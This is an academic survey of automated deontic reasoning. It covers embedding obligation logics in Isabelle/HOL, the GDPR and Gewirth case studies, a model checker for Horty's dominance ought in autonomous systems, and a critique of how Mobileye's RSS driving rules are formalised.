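The hospital example's stringency premise amounts to ⊗_i φ → [i]φ, the claim that agent i never breaches a duty. We can imitate the search for a counter-model to it. There is none with one world, because that world must be ideal, so a duty to φ makes φ true there, and i sees to it. With two worlds, suppose i has the cells {w1} and {w2}, and w1 is the only ideal world and the only one where φ holds. Then at w2, i ought to see to φ but does not. If there is a second agent, giving it the single choice {w1, w2} preserves independence. An overseer can read this counter-model as a case in which the agent chose the wrong cell.

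Nitpick can also look for a model in which a set of premises is true, and finding one would show that the premises are consistent. A bare proof checker cannot do this. The hospital example needed a consistency check, because Athena could have proved anything from codes J and O* combined.

### LogiKEy and its three layers

Benzmüller and colleagues organise this kind of work into three layers in a framework called LogiKEy. The first contains logics and combinations of logics. The second uses them to formalise a body of norms, such as a statute or a moral theory. The third applies the norms to concrete cases, for instance in a component that reviews an autonomous system's proposed actions before the system carries them out. Problems in a higher layer can lead the designer to revise a lower one, including the logic itself.

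LogiKEy requires a proof that each embedding is *faithful*, which means that a formula is valid in the original logic exactly when its translation is valid in HOL. Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent proved this for Lennart Åqvist's system E, a logic of conditional obligation whose embedding takes about 30 lines of code. Without such a theorem, a checked proof may rest on rules that are not those of the intended logic. But a faithfulness proof on paper cannot rule out a mistake in the Isabelle file. *Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL* (2025) therefore defines both deep and shallow embeddings of simple logics and automates the proof that they agree. *First-Order Modal Logic in HOL* (2026) extends the method to a logic with quantifiers.

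One LogiKEy case study concerns the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The first version uses standard deontic logic, with these premises:

1. Data belonging to Europeans is protected, and the data set d1 belongs to Peter, who is European.
2. Protected data ought to be processed lawfully.
3. If protected data has not been processed lawfully, it ought to be erased.
4. It ought to be the case that, if protected data is processed lawfully, it is not erased.
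5. d1 has not been processed lawfully.

The fourth premise comes from outside the GDPR, for example from a company's agreement with a customer. Nitpick found no model of the five premises, and one of Isabelle's provers derived a contradiction within a few milliseconds. Premises 2 and 4 imply that d1 ought not to be erased, while premises 3 and 5 imply that it ought to be. Standard deontic logic does not allow conflicting duties, so anything follows from the premises, and the provers also derived a duty to kill Mary, the other person in the example.

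Replacing the impersonal "ought" with the company's duty ⊗_c would not help, because dominance oughts combine in the same way and cannot conflict either. Switching to conditional obligations does help. With the norms rewritten in system E, Nitpick found a model of the premises and a counter-model to the duty to kill Mary. The provers also searched for a contradiction but reached their 20-second limit without finding one. Benzmüller and colleagues take this to mean that no contradiction is derivable, which follows from the existence of the model but not from the time-out alone.

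A larger case study, by David Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, puts the quantifiers to work. The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must accept that all such agents have a right to freedom and well-being. In the formalisation, agent a has a right to a property if it ought to be that nobody interferes with a's having it, which requires quantification over both agents and properties. The argument goes roughly as follows:

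1. I act for some purpose, so I regard that purpose as good.
2. I need freedom and well-being for any purpose whatsoever, so they are necessary goods for me.
3. I ought therefore to pursue them, and others ought not to interfere.
4. The same reasoning is open to every agent who acts for a purpose, so every such agent has the right.

Isabelle checked a proof at about this level of detail. Automatic provers filled in the smaller steps and helped reveal and fix some minor errors in Gewirth's argument. The proof also depends on added axioms, including one that every purposive agent is essentially a purposive agent. A critic of Gewirth can now reject a specific axiom instead of arguing about whether the conclusion follows.

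### Drivers, norms and moral luck

Neither case study represents what agents can choose. *Deontic Agency and Moral Luck* (Meder, 2018) represents these choices by embedding Emiliano Lorini's temporal STIT logic, which adds operators for the past, the future and what all the agents bring about together. This logic has no "ought" operator, so Meder takes obligations from input/output logic, which represents each norm as a pair (condition, obligation) and derives the obligations that the given facts trigger.

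Sledgehammer proved most of the STIT laws that Meder tried. Nitpick found a two-world counter-model to the claim that an agent who can guarantee φ ∨ ψ can guarantee φ or can guarantee ψ. In this model, the agent has only one choice, which leaves both worlds open, and φ holds in one world and ψ in the other.

Meder then encoded an example from Horty's book in which two drivers approach each other on a one-lane road. They crash if both swerve or if both drive straight on, and they cannot communicate. As with the cyclists who only had to pick the same side, dominance gives neither driver a duty, so the encoding adds two norms by hand. If the second driver swerves, the first ought to drive straight on, and if the second drives straight on, the first ought to swerve. Given that the second driver swerves, Sledgehammer proved that the first ought to drive straight on. Nitpick refuted a duty for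 the first to swerve, both in that case and when nothing is known about what the second driver does.

The choice of embedding affects what the provers can do. Meder tried two ways of triggering obligations. The simpler one, out₁, applies the norms to everything that follows from the facts, and its embedding requires the prover to find up to three triggered obligations that together imply the desired one. Sledgehammer often timed out on this embedding, and in the driving example it succeeded only after Meder had supplied a specific model. The other, out₂, also allows reasoning by cases, so if x is obligatory given a and also given b, it is obligatory given a-or-b. Although out₂ is logically stronger, it can be translated into ordinary modal logic, and with that translation the tools settled every example in the thesis correctly.

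The last test concerns moral luck. Two neighbours drive home equally drunk, and a child runs in front of one of the cars and is killed. The norms are that nobody is killed or hurt, that driving is careful, and that anyone unable to drive carefully stays put. All three obligations apply to both neighbours, but Meder counts two violations for the driver who kills the child and one for the other, although they made the same choice. Both drivers also breached their duty to stay put, the one breach that was plainly under their control, but the count omits it because no premise links staying put with not driving.

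### When both searches fail

Running Sledgehammer and Nitpick side by side can fail to settle whether a formula is valid, even though a valid formula has no counter-model and an invalid one has no proof. Meder's thesis gives examples of two ways this can happen.

The independence axiom says that if agent 1 can secure φ and agent 2 can secure ψ, they can secure both together. Sledgehammer found no proof of it and Nitpick found no counter-model, but it follows from the encoded conditions in a few steps. Let u be a world where agent 1 secures φ, and v a world where agent 2 secures ψ. By the encoded independence condition, some world x lies in both agent 1's cell at u and agent 2's cell at v. Since φ holds throughout the first cell and ψ throughout the second, agent 1 secures φ and agent 2 secures ψ at x. A user who knows this proof can enter it in Isabelle by hand, but could not tell from the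 two failed searches that it exists.

The other failure concerns time. In Lorini's logic every world has a later one, "later" is transitive, and no world is later than itself. From any world we can keep moving to later worlds, and we can never return to one already visited, because transitivity would then make it later than itself. Every model is therefore infinite. Nitpick searches only finite models, so it cannot find a counter-model even to p ∧ ¬p, which is false everywhere.

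Meder added the conditions one at a time until Nitpick could no longer build a model, and traced the problem to the requirement that every world have a later one. Dropping this requirement allows time to have a last moment, at which "always φ from now on" and "always ¬φ from now on" are both true because nothing comes afterwards, so one of Lorini's axioms fails. Proofs in the weakened logic still hold in the original, which only has more assumptions. Counter-models may not carry over, because time may end in them.

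Lawniczak (2025), in *Towards Automated Ethical Reasoning*, ran into the same obstacle while representing parts of the EU's AI Act in Isabelle. The thesis embeds van Berkel and Lyon's temporal deontic STIT logic, which does have an agent's "ought". Nitpick found no model, and Lawniczak gives a proof of infinity. Changing one constraint produced counterexamples to some axioms. Lawniczak also tried adding agents to a logic of conditional obligation, but in one version Nitpick timed out on duties that Article 16 places on providers of high-risk AI systems.

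Benzmüller and colleagues say that the problem of infinite models comes from the axioms of STIT logic. That is true of these temporal versions but not of the single-moment logic embedded at the start of this section, in which every consistent formula has a finite model. For that logic, a complete prover and a finite model finder could together settle every formula if both ran without limits. In practice both have limits on time or size, and when both give up, the user does not learn whether the formula is valid.

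HOL is undecidable, but Benzmüller and colleagues argue that a decidable problem can stay decidable when translated into it. In a modal logic where □ depends on a relation R, the validity of □(φ ∧ ψ) becomes ∀w. ∀v. (R w v → (φ v ∧ ψ v)). This formula belongs to the guarded fragment, a decidable part of first-order logic in which relations restrict the quantifiers, and the solvers behind Isabelle handle such formulas well. The example does not carry over directly to deontic STIT, because the independence condition ranges over all pairs of worlds with no relation to restrict them. Deontic STIT is still decidable by Murakami's theorem, but general-purpose provers do not use that theorem.

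### The case for a general tool

The best argument for embedding is that trying a new logic takes little work. A specialist prover for a single deontic logic requires expertise and tedious programming, while an embedding may take a page of definitions. *Public Announcement Logic in HOL* (2020) recommends the method for exploring and prototyping new logics and combinations of logics, especially those with quantifiers. Any improvement in the external provers also benefits every embedded logic. Speed is less predictable. In early experiments with embedded modal logics, reported in *Simple Type Theory as Framework for Combining Logics* (2010), an Isabelle model finder needed 34.4 and 39.7 seconds to find counterexamples to two formulas, whereas the GDPR contradiction took milliseconds.

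The technique would also work in other proof assistants. Lean has a richer type system than Isabelle, but Benzmüller and colleagues chose Isabelle for its automation. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026), which presents LogiKEy as a way to teach logic, cites work in Lean 4 on Gödel's ontological argument for the existence of God. That work is closely related to these projects, though it does not involve deontic logic.

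Meder suggested handling the drunk drivers, whose obligations contradicted the facts, with a form of input/output logic that sets aside norms that clash with given constraints. In 2026, *Constrained Input/Output Logic in HOL*, by Farjami and Pasetto, embedded that logic in Isabelle. Its list of logics that LogiKEy supports for reasoning about norms includes standard deontic logic, system E and input/output logic, but no STIT logic. The theses of Meder and Lawniczak are still the main experiments with duties that depend on what each agent can choose, and Meder left the proof of faithfulness to future work.

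With several logics in one system, researchers can also test how much a verdict depends on the choice of logic. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) does this for the ethical reasoning of language models, using Isabelle embeddings of standard deontic logic and two logics of conditional obligation. In one example from medical ethics, a principle such as respect for autonomy makes a fact about a patient a *reason* for some action. None of the logics has an operator for reasons. System E, one of the two conditional logics, can approximate a reason as a conditional duty to act given the fact. Standard deontic logic applies "ought" only to the general principle and the final verdict, so the step from the fact to the action has no deontic operator.

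## Checking whether a modelled system has an obligation

Nitpick failed on temporal STIT logic because every model of it is infinite. But a finite-state machine that runs forever can describe an infinite model, and Shea-Blymyer and Abbas used such machines to build the first model checker for Horty's dominance ought. The user supplies a finite-state model of an agent, a state, and a possible obligation, and the program computes whether the agent has that obligation in that state.

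### From a machine to a tree of histories

The machine is called a stit automaton. It consists of:

- a finite set of states, one of them initial, each labelled with the atomic sentences that are true in it
- a finite set of actions
- transitions, each of which leads from one state to another by one action
- a number for each transition, its *weight*
- an accumulation function, which turns the endless sequence of weights along a run into a single value.

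An action can have several transitions out of the same state, and the agent does not control which one occurs. Two different actions cannot lead from one state to the same next state, but a modeller can get around this by copying the next state.

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel up one floor. From the lobby it can use the lift, an outdoor ramp or the stairs, and each has two possible outcomes. The robot then stays in the state it reaches and collects the same weight at every step.

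| Action | Next state | First weight | Every later weight | True in the next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | L1 | 4 | 4 | indoors |
| Lift | L2 | 3 | 2 | indoors, late |
| Ramp | R1 | 1 | 6 | outdoors |
| Ramp | R2 | 1 | 5 | outdoors, late |
| Stairs | S1 | 5 | 0 | indoors, dropped |
| Stairs | S2 | 3 | 1 | indoors |

An automaton unfolds into a tree with the chosen state as its root. Each transition out of that state leads to a new moment, and the unfolding continues from each new moment without end. An infinite path through the tree is a history, and the accumulation function computes its value from its weights. Histories replace the worlds of the single-moment models. The agent's choice cells at a moment group the histories by the action taken there, so the robot has three cells in the lobby, with two histories in each.

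Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, spell out this construction and prove that it yields a proper STIT model. Among other things, two histories that are still together at a later moment must lie in the same cell now, because an agent cannot choose now between futures that separate only later.

### Three ways to add up weights

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give three examples of accumulation functions:

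- The *minimum* is the lowest weight on the history. If each weight is a car's time to collision, the best history is the one whose closest call is the least close.
- The *discounted sum* is w₀ + γw₁ + γ²w₂ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1, so later steps count for less.
- The *long-run average* is the limit of the average over the first n steps as n grows.

A plain sum of the weights does not work as a measure of a history's value. As Shea-Blymyer and Abbas note, if all the weights are positive, every history has infinite value and every future is ideal.

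For the robot, take γ = ½. The later weights then contribute c/2 + c/4 + … = c, so the discounted sum is simply the first weight plus the later one. The long-run average ignores the first weight altogether. These are the lowest and highest values that each action can lead to:

| Action | Minimum | Discounted sum | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 2 to 4 | 5 to 8 | 2 to 4 |
| Ramp | 1 to 1 | 6 to 7 | 5 to 6 |
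| Stairs | 0 to 1 | 4 to 5 | 0 to 1 |

Where the history starts can also matter. The robot may have reached the lobby by an earlier transition, and we could count that weight too. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that counting earlier weights doesn't change the agent's obligations under the discounted sum or the long-run average. Including i earlier steps multiplies every discounted sum by γⁱ and adds the same constant to each, so their ranking stays the same. A finite number of earlier steps has no effect on a long-run average.

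Their proof does not and could not cover the minimum. Suppose the robot had a near miss of weight 1 on its way to the lobby. Every history through the lift or the ramp is then worth exactly 1 when counted from before the near miss, so the robot no longer has a reason to prefer the lift. The model checker avoids this problem by always starting from the state in question, which leaves out the near miss.

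### Saying what the agent has to ensure

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas write the content of a duty in CTL*, a standard language for verifying hardware and software. Along one history, Xφ means that φ holds at the next moment, Fφ that φ holds now or at some later moment, and Gφ that φ holds now and at every later moment. The quantifiers ∀ and ∃ range over the histories that are still open, so ∀φ is our earlier □φ, and ∃φ is ◇φ. For example, ∀G¬dropped means that the robot never drops the parcel, whatever happens.

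In an automaton, atomic sentences are true or false at states, so they have the same truth value on every history through a moment, and an agent's present choice can't affect them. The duty to ride left, written ⊗_j jade-left in the cyclists example, therefore becomes ⊗_j X jade-left.

### Algorithm 1

A duty ⊗_i φ holds when every optimal action guarantees φ. The algorithm first looks for the optimal actions and then tests each of them:

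1. List the actions available in the starting state.
2. For each action, build an automaton whose runs are exactly those runs of the original that begin with this action.
3. Compute the lowest value ℓ and the highest value u of any run of that automaton.
4. Discard an action if some other action's ℓ is greater than its u. The worst the other action can lead to is then better than the best this one can.
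5. For each action that is left, use an ordinary CTL* model checker to find out whether φ holds on all runs of its automaton.
6. Answer "yes" if φ passes every test in step 5, and "no" otherwise.

Step 2 must remove the other actions only from the robot's first choice at the starting state. Deleting them from the state altogether would leave the robot with only one of its three ways up if it came back to the lobby for a second parcel. The algorithm therefore joins the trimmed automaton to a full copy of the original and redirects every transition that returns to the start so that it enters the full copy instead.

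For the robot with the discounted sum, the largest ℓ is the ramp's 6. The algorithm discards the stairs, which reach only 5, and keeps the lift, which reaches 8. The robot has an obligation never to drop the parcel, ⊗G¬dropped, because neither the lift nor the ramp ever leads to a dropped parcel. It does not have the obligation ⊗X indoors, because the ramp is outdoors.

With the minimum, the largest ℓ is the lift's 2, while the ramp and the stairs can each reach at most 1. Only the lift remains, so the robot ought to stay indoors. With the long-run average, only the ramp remains, so the robot ought to go outdoors. The transitions and weights are the same in all three cases, so changing the accumulation function alone can reverse an obligation.

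The algorithm also accepts formulas about what an agent does *deliberately*. An agent deliberately sees to φ when it sees to φ and φ was not already settled, written [i]φ ∧ ¬□φ. To check this, step 5 also tests whether φ holds on all runs of the original automaton. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas leave out deeper nesting for brevity.

### Finding the extreme values, and what it costs

How hard step 3 is depends on the accumulation function. For the minimum, it is enough to look at runs that follow a path without repetitions and then go round a single loop for ever. There are finitely many of these, and the extreme values always occur among them. (The 2020 version took u to be the largest weight the agent can reach, which is wrong: a run with a first weight of 1 and 100 ever after has a minimum of 1.)

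An automaton can have exponentially many loops, so listing them may be slow. A faster way to find u is to delete all transitions with a weight below some threshold and check whether an endless run from the start remains. The value of u is the highest threshold at which one does.

For the discounted sum, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas turn the automaton into a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions with random outcomes, and solve it by value iteration. To find the best history, we can pretend that the agent controls everything, including which transition an action leads to. Value iteration starts with an estimate of 0 for every state. It then repeatedly replaces each state's estimate with the largest value, over the available transitions, of the transition's weight plus γ times the next state's estimate. The estimates converge to the best values. The same procedure with all weights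 negated finds the worst history.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas put the cost of the whole algorithm at

O(2σ(|T| + c_λ + |T|·2^|φ|)).

Here |T| is the number of states and transitions, σ is the largest number of transitions out of any state, and c_λ is the time needed to find the extreme values. No state has more than σ actions, so there are at most σ rounds. Each round copies the automaton, computes two extreme values and makes at most two calls to the CTL* checker. The last term is the time for one such call, which doubles with every symbol added to φ. At twenty symbols the factor is about a million, though this is a worst case and obligations tend to be short.

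The computation required grows only in proportion to |T|, but |T| can be very large when there are several agents. To model them together, one takes the product of their automata, in which each state combines one state from each agent. Five agents with ten states each give 100,000 combinations.

### Having a duty is not meeting it

A "yes" from the model checker means that the agent has an obligation, not that it will fulfil it. With the minimum, the robot has a duty to stay indoors, but it can still take the ramp. An ordinary model checker would therefore find ∀X indoors false, which is consistent with the robot having the duty.

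This explains the division of labour in Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's 2020 paper. A system designer makes sure that the system has the right duties, and a control engineer then builds a controller that fulfils them. The designer uses the model checker, in effect, to test whether the weights favour what they were meant to favour.

The weights may also create obligations that nobody intended, because anything true of all the optimal histories is an obligation. For example, if all of them keep the motor's energy use under some limit, the agent ought to keep it under that limit.

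The agent also does not have to know what its duty is. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019), in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*, discuss a puzzle of Horty's in which an agent may bet on which side of a hidden coin faces up. A correct bet wins €10, a wrong one wins nothing, and not betting is worth €5. The only optimal action is to bet on the side that faces up. The agent therefore ought to gamble in either case, and can work out that it ought to, but does not know which bet to make. Algorithm 1 would report the same duties, since it starts from a state and does not check whether the agent can tell which state it is in. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen add a second, subjective ought that compares actions across all the situations the agent cannot tell apart, and under it the agent has no duty to gamble.

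Shea-Blymyer and Abbas suggest viewing dominance informally as the logic of utility maximisation, because an agent that always acts optimally meets all its duties. I find this too generous, because an action's range of values also covers the agent's own later mistakes. In an example tree that Shea-Blymyer uses, an agent first chooses between K₁ and K₂. K₂ always yields 10. After K₁, the agent chooses again, between an action worth 3, one worth 8, and one that yields either 7 or 9. K₁'s value thus ranges from 3 to 9, and K₂ is optimal.

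If K₂ is worth 7 instead of 10, any planner that maximises what it can be sure of would take K₁ and then the 8. But the range of K₁ still starts at 3, so neither action dominates the other and the agent has no obligation to take K₁. This result comes from Horty's definition, not from the algorithm.

### Duties under a condition

Many duties are conditional. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use Horty's conditional ought, ⊗_i(φ/B), which means that agent i ought to see to it that φ under condition B. Let X be the set of histories on which B is true.

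1. Keep only the actions that contain at least one history in X.
2. K′ weakly dominates K given X when K ∩ S ∩ X ≤ K′ ∩ S ∩ X in every state S, where a state is what remains open once every other agent has chosen. Strict dominance and optimality follow as before.
3. ⊗_i(φ/B) is true when every action that is optimal given X guarantees φ.

Shea-Blymyer illustrates this with a rule for holiday cottages. Having no fence is worth 9, a white fence 8 and a fence of another colour 7, so the owner ought to have no fence. Given that there is a fence, only the 8 and the 7 are compared, so the fence ought to be white.

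The conditional ought differs from "if B, then i ought to see to φ", in which the duty still depends on a comparison of all histories. The earlier example of the robot with the discounted sum shows the difference when the condition is X late. The stairs never make the robot late, so they are excluded. The late history through the lift is worth 5 and the one through the ramp is worth 6, so the robot ought to go outdoors, given that it will be late. Without the condition, the lift is just as optimal as the ramp, so the robot has no such duty, even on the histories where it is in fact late.

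The third step requires an optimal action to guarantee φ on all its histories, including those where B is false. Surprisingly, this means that the robot has no duty to be late given that it will be late. The ramp is the only optimal action, and it does not guarantee lateness, so ⊗(X late/X late) is false.

There is also a gap in the second step. Independence ensures that K ∩ S is never empty, but K ∩ S ∩ X can be, and comparisons with an empty set hold trivially. Suppose an agent has three actions, the others' choices produce three states, and the condition rules out the combinations marked with a dash:

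| | S₁ | S₂ | S₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| K₁ | 1 | – | 2 |
| K₂ | 2 | 1 | – |
| K₃ | – | 2 | 1 |

K₁ and K₂ can be compared only in S₁, where K₂ is better, so K₂ strictly dominates K₁. Likewise, K₃ dominates K₂ in S₂, and K₁ dominates K₃ in S₃. No action is optimal, so the third step makes everything obligatory under the condition, including contradictions. Having finitely many choices rules this out for unconditional duties but not for conditional ones.

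### Algorithms 2 and 3

To check conditional duties, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas require the condition B to have a finite horizon, meaning that after some number of steps τ it is certain whether a history satisfies B. "Late at the next step" meets this requirement with τ = 1, but "never late" generally does not, because being on time for any finite number of steps does not confirm it.

Algorithm 3 follows an action step by step up to the horizon and abandons a path as soon as B can no longer hold on it. For each path that satisfies B, it builds an automaton that must follow that path for the first τ steps and is unrestricted afterwards. Algorithm 2 then computes the extreme values of these automata, merges them into one range per action, and continues as in Algorithm 1. In the late robot example, only two paths satisfy B, one through L2 and one through R2.

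The printed pseudocode has two slips that an implementation needs to correct. Algorithm 2 sets ℓ to the largest of an action's lowest values instead of the smallest. If one path of an action yields 1 to 3 and another yields 6 to 8, the action would count as 6 to 8 and wrongly eliminate a rival worth 4 to 5. The algorithm would then test too few actions and could report a duty that the agent does not have. Algorithm 3, read literally, stops at the first suitable path, although its stated result is the set of all suitable paths.

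The price of a condition is high. The bound is now

O(σ(|T| + σ^τ·|T|²·2^|B| + σ^τ·c_λ) + σ|T|·2^|φ|),

and the new factor σ^τ counts the paths up to the horizon. With four transitions out of each state and a horizon of ten steps, there are about a million.

### Where the algorithm departs from Horty

Step 4 of Algorithm 1 compares the full ranges of two actions. Horty compares them state by state, and this can make a difference. Suppose that Jade, riding towards Kai, gets these values:

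| Jade's choice | Kai left | Kai right | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 5 | 1 | 1 to 5 |
| Right | 4 | 0 | 0 to 4 |

Riding left scores one point more than riding right whatever Kai does, so it strictly dominates, and Jade ought to ride left. But the two actions' ranges of possible scores overlap, so the algorithm keeps both. Since one of them does not guarantee that Jade rides left, the algorithm returns that she has no obligation to do so.

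The correctness proof does not expose the difference because it misstates the definition of dominance. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas define dominance with states, as Horty does, but in the proof, in the appendix of their 2020 paper, they write that "by definition" K′ weakly dominates K exactly when the highest value in K is no greater than the lowest value in K′. That is true only if there is a single state, which is the case when no other agent has a choice at that moment, or when the question is what all the agents ought to do as one group. It is not the case for one agent among several who choose at once, although both papers say that their method covers automata for several agents. When Shea-Blymyer and Abbas add a second car to their driving example, they include its behaviour in the transitions of the first, so the algorithm has no separate choices to sort by.

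If step 4 discards an action, some other action is better on every one of its histories, and so in every state. Horty's definition would therefore discard the action too. The algorithm may keep actions that the definition would discard, so only a "no" can be mistaken.

The opposite holds for permissions. An agent is permitted to see to φ when it has no duty to see to ¬φ, so whenever the algorithm misses a duty to see to ¬φ, it wrongly reports that the agent may see to φ. For example, it would report that Jade may ride on the right, which is the worse kind of mistake for a safety check.

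There is a case for using the full ranges, because sure-thing reasoning requires Kai's choice to be independent of Jade's. If Kai sees what Jade does and reacts, riding left may lead to 1 and riding right to 4, so left is no longer obviously better. Horty's definition allows for this. If Kai chooses a moment after Jade, there is only one state at the moment of Jade's choice, and Jade has no duty under Horty's definition either. Ruhr University Bochum's *Session 10*, a page of course notes on Horty's theory, gives a similar warning about students who argue that they will be happier if they slack, whether they pass or fail, when passing depends on whether they study.

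Ramírez Abarca and Broersen compare the full ranges of actions, using all their histories and no states, so Jade has no duty to ride left in their logic either. But Algorithm 1 does not compute exactly the same ought as their logic, because it treats ties differently.

### Ties

For Horty and for Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, one action strictly dominates another if it is at least as good and the reverse does not hold. Algorithm 1 uses a stricter condition, under which the lowest value of the better action must *exceed* the highest value of the other.

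Suppose a car will certainly crash if it accelerates (value 0) and may or may not crash if it brakes (value 0 or 5). Only the car has a choice, so there is a single state. Braking is never worse than accelerating and may be better, so by Horty's definition the car ought to brake. Algorithm 1 compares the lowest value of braking, 0, with the highest value of accelerating, also 0, and keeps both actions, so it reports no duty to brake. Such ties will be common wherever all crashes get the same worst score.

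In another example, the cyclists with the keep-left values, Algorithm 1 misses Jade's duty to ride left because of a tie at 0. Riding left is worth 1 or 0 to her, and riding right is worth 0 either way. A model checker that followed Horty's definition would find the duty, as would one that compared full ranges but treated ties as Ramírez Abarca and Broersen do.

The correct rule discards an action with range ℓ to u when another has a range ℓ′ to u′ with ℓ′ ≥ u, unless all four numbers are equal. Replacing "greater than" by "at least" in step 4 would omit this exception. Two actions that are both worth exactly 3 would then eliminate each other, and if no action is left, everything is obligatory.

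The missing states can also be restored, provided that each transition records what every agent does. Each of the agent's actions then gets a separate range of values for each combination of the other agents' choices. K′ weakly dominates K if, in every combination, the lowest value of K′ is at least the highest value of K. It strictly dominates K if, in addition, K does not weakly dominate K′. For Jade, this means comparing 5 with 4 and 1 with 0, which recovers the duty to ride left. The method requires one round of computation per combination, so four other cars with three actions each require 81 rounds.

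## Driving rules, probabilities and other uses of model checking

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas applied Horty's logic to self-driving cars. They translated an industry proposal for careful driving into formulas and derived a troubling consequence by hand. They also ran their model checker on a published controller for highway driving.

### Mobileye's rules for careful driving

The proposal, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), comes from Intel's Mobileye division. A car with traffic on every side cannot stop its neighbours from hitting it, as Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) observe in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They therefore require only that a car never cause an accident, and they turn the duty of care in tort law into five rules:

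1. Don't run into the car ahead.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Wait until others give you the right of way.
4. Take care where visibility is poor.
5. Avoid any accident that you can avoid without causing another.

They then work out the physics. For the first rule, suppose the front car suddenly brakes, and the rear car goes on accelerating for its whole response time ρ before it brakes too. To avoid a collision, the rear car needs a gap of at least

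d = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B,

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration, b is the least braking it will apply, and B is the hardest braking it expects from the front car. If both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 1 s and a, b and B equal to 2, 4 and 8 m/s², the gap must be 56.5 metres.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that, if the car ahead does not reverse or brake harder than B, a car that brakes as required whenever the gap is too small never hits it. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, sees such mathematical proofs that following the rules guarantees safety as the distinctive feature of RSS.

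### From rules to formulas

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas leave out the physics because they want conclusions about a car's decisions that do not depend on its engine and brakes. They formalise the first three rules and add a sixth, that a car need not wait for a perfect gap before changing lanes. They base this rule on a passage in which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn against overcautious driving.

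They omit rules 4 and 5 as too vague. The short wording of rule 5 is vague, but the RSS paper also defines the rule precisely. It applies when another car fails to respond properly to danger and our car has a manoeuvre that would avoid the collision if the other car carried on as it was. Our car must then perform the manoeuvre, unless that would prevent it from responding properly to another road user.

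For the first rule they consider two formulas. Let *hit* mean that the car collides with the one ahead, and let Dφ, short for [i]φ ∧ ¬□φ, mean that the car deliberately sees to φ. (With only one car in question, ⊗ needs no subscript.)

- ⊗¬hit: the car ought to see to it that it does not hit the car ahead.
- ⊗¬D hit: the car ought to see to it that it does not *deliberately* hit the car ahead.

If a collision becomes unavoidable, the first duty lapses, because ought implies can, but the second remains and the car fulfils it trivially. Over a long stretch of road, no single action can rule out every collision. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas write that the car would then keep violating the first duty, but by the same principle it would not have that duty. The second duty is very lax, since an action complies if it leaves open one collision-free future, however improbable.

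The formula for the second rule requires that whenever the car cuts in, it does not do so recklessly. This reduces to ⊗G¬reckless, where *reckless* is an atomic sentence, so the modeller must still settle the hard question of what counts as reckless.

The third rule caused more trouble. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's first version forbids the car to proceed unless everybody has given way. Suppose the car is sliding into a junction on a wet road. Under this rule, it ought either not to proceed or to have everybody give way. Since it can't avoid proceeding, it ought to see to it that everybody gives way. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas find this unreasonable and propose ⊗G(¬granted → ¬proceed) instead. But "if not granted, then not proceeding" is equivalent to "granted or not proceeding", so by the same reasoning the sliding car ought to see to it that it has the right of way. They also add a duty for all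 the cars as a group to give somebody the right of way, since otherwise traffic would come to a standstill.

Under the sixth rule, now a permission, a car that wants to change lanes may refrain from deliberately waiting for the right of way. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas made this a duty in their 2020 version, where they state that the duty and the third rule can both hold in a model even if every optimal action includes a history on which the car takes the right of way. This contradicts the definition of the dominance ought, because the third rule holds only if every optimal action excludes such histories. The claim does not appear in the 2021 paper.

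### May a car help others to crash?

An RSS car works out its proper response to each other car separately and then obeys the strictest of the resulting limits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call these star-shape calculations. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas take them to imply that accidents between two other cars are not our car's concern. They object that a driver who brakes repeatedly can make the car behind brake too, so that a third car runs into it. A sudden move across two lanes can likewise startle a neighbour into a collision. Their derivation takes φ to be a crash between two other cars that our car is able to facilitate:

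1. Dφ means that the car facilitates the crash.
2. D¬Dφ means that the car refrains from facilitating it.
3. D¬D¬Dφ means that the car refrains from refraining.
4. RSS permits the car to refrain from refraining.
5. D¬D¬Dφ is equivalent to Dφ.
6. RSS therefore permits the car to facilitate the crash.

Line 5 is a theorem from Horty's book, and we can check it by hand. If the crash is settled, or if no action of the car makes it certain, both formulas are false everywhere. Otherwise, the car has actions of two kinds:

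| | Actions that make the crash certain | Actions that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Dφ | true | false |
| D¬Dφ | false | true |
| D¬D¬Dφ | true | false |

The first and last rows match, so anyone who accepts line 4 has already accepted line 6, which says the same thing in different words. The argument therefore depends on line 4. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas support that line with two remarks from the RSS paper. One, on star-shape calculations, explains how to combine the limits on acceleration and does not mention accidents between other cars. It yields a permission only if whatever the rules do not forbid is assumed to be allowed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also write that a car "should never cause an accident", without restricting this to accidents in which it is involved.

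Line 1 is doubtful too, because Dφ requires the car's choice to make the crash certain. In the braking example, the third driver could have kept a greater distance, so the first car did not see to the crash, just as McNamara's gunman did not see to the hit. The formal conclusion therefore does not apply to either of the examples that motivated it.

These objections do not remove the underlying worry, because limits worked out for each pair of cars do not account for how two other cars will affect each other. A defender of RSS could reply that the third driver broke the first rule, and that nobody crashes if everybody complies. But some drivers do not comply, and the fifth rule sometimes requires a car to make up for the mistakes of others.

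### A highway controller

For the model-checking study, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas chose Alain Girault's 2004 controller for entering and leaving a highway. If every car uses it, no cars collide, and each car either completes its manoeuvre or safely gives up. They modelled the controller as a stit automaton and wrote a checker in Python that calls the existing model checker nuXmv for the CTL* formulas. In this model other cars may drive recklessly, so a collision can follow from every state except doNotEnter, where the car has given up.

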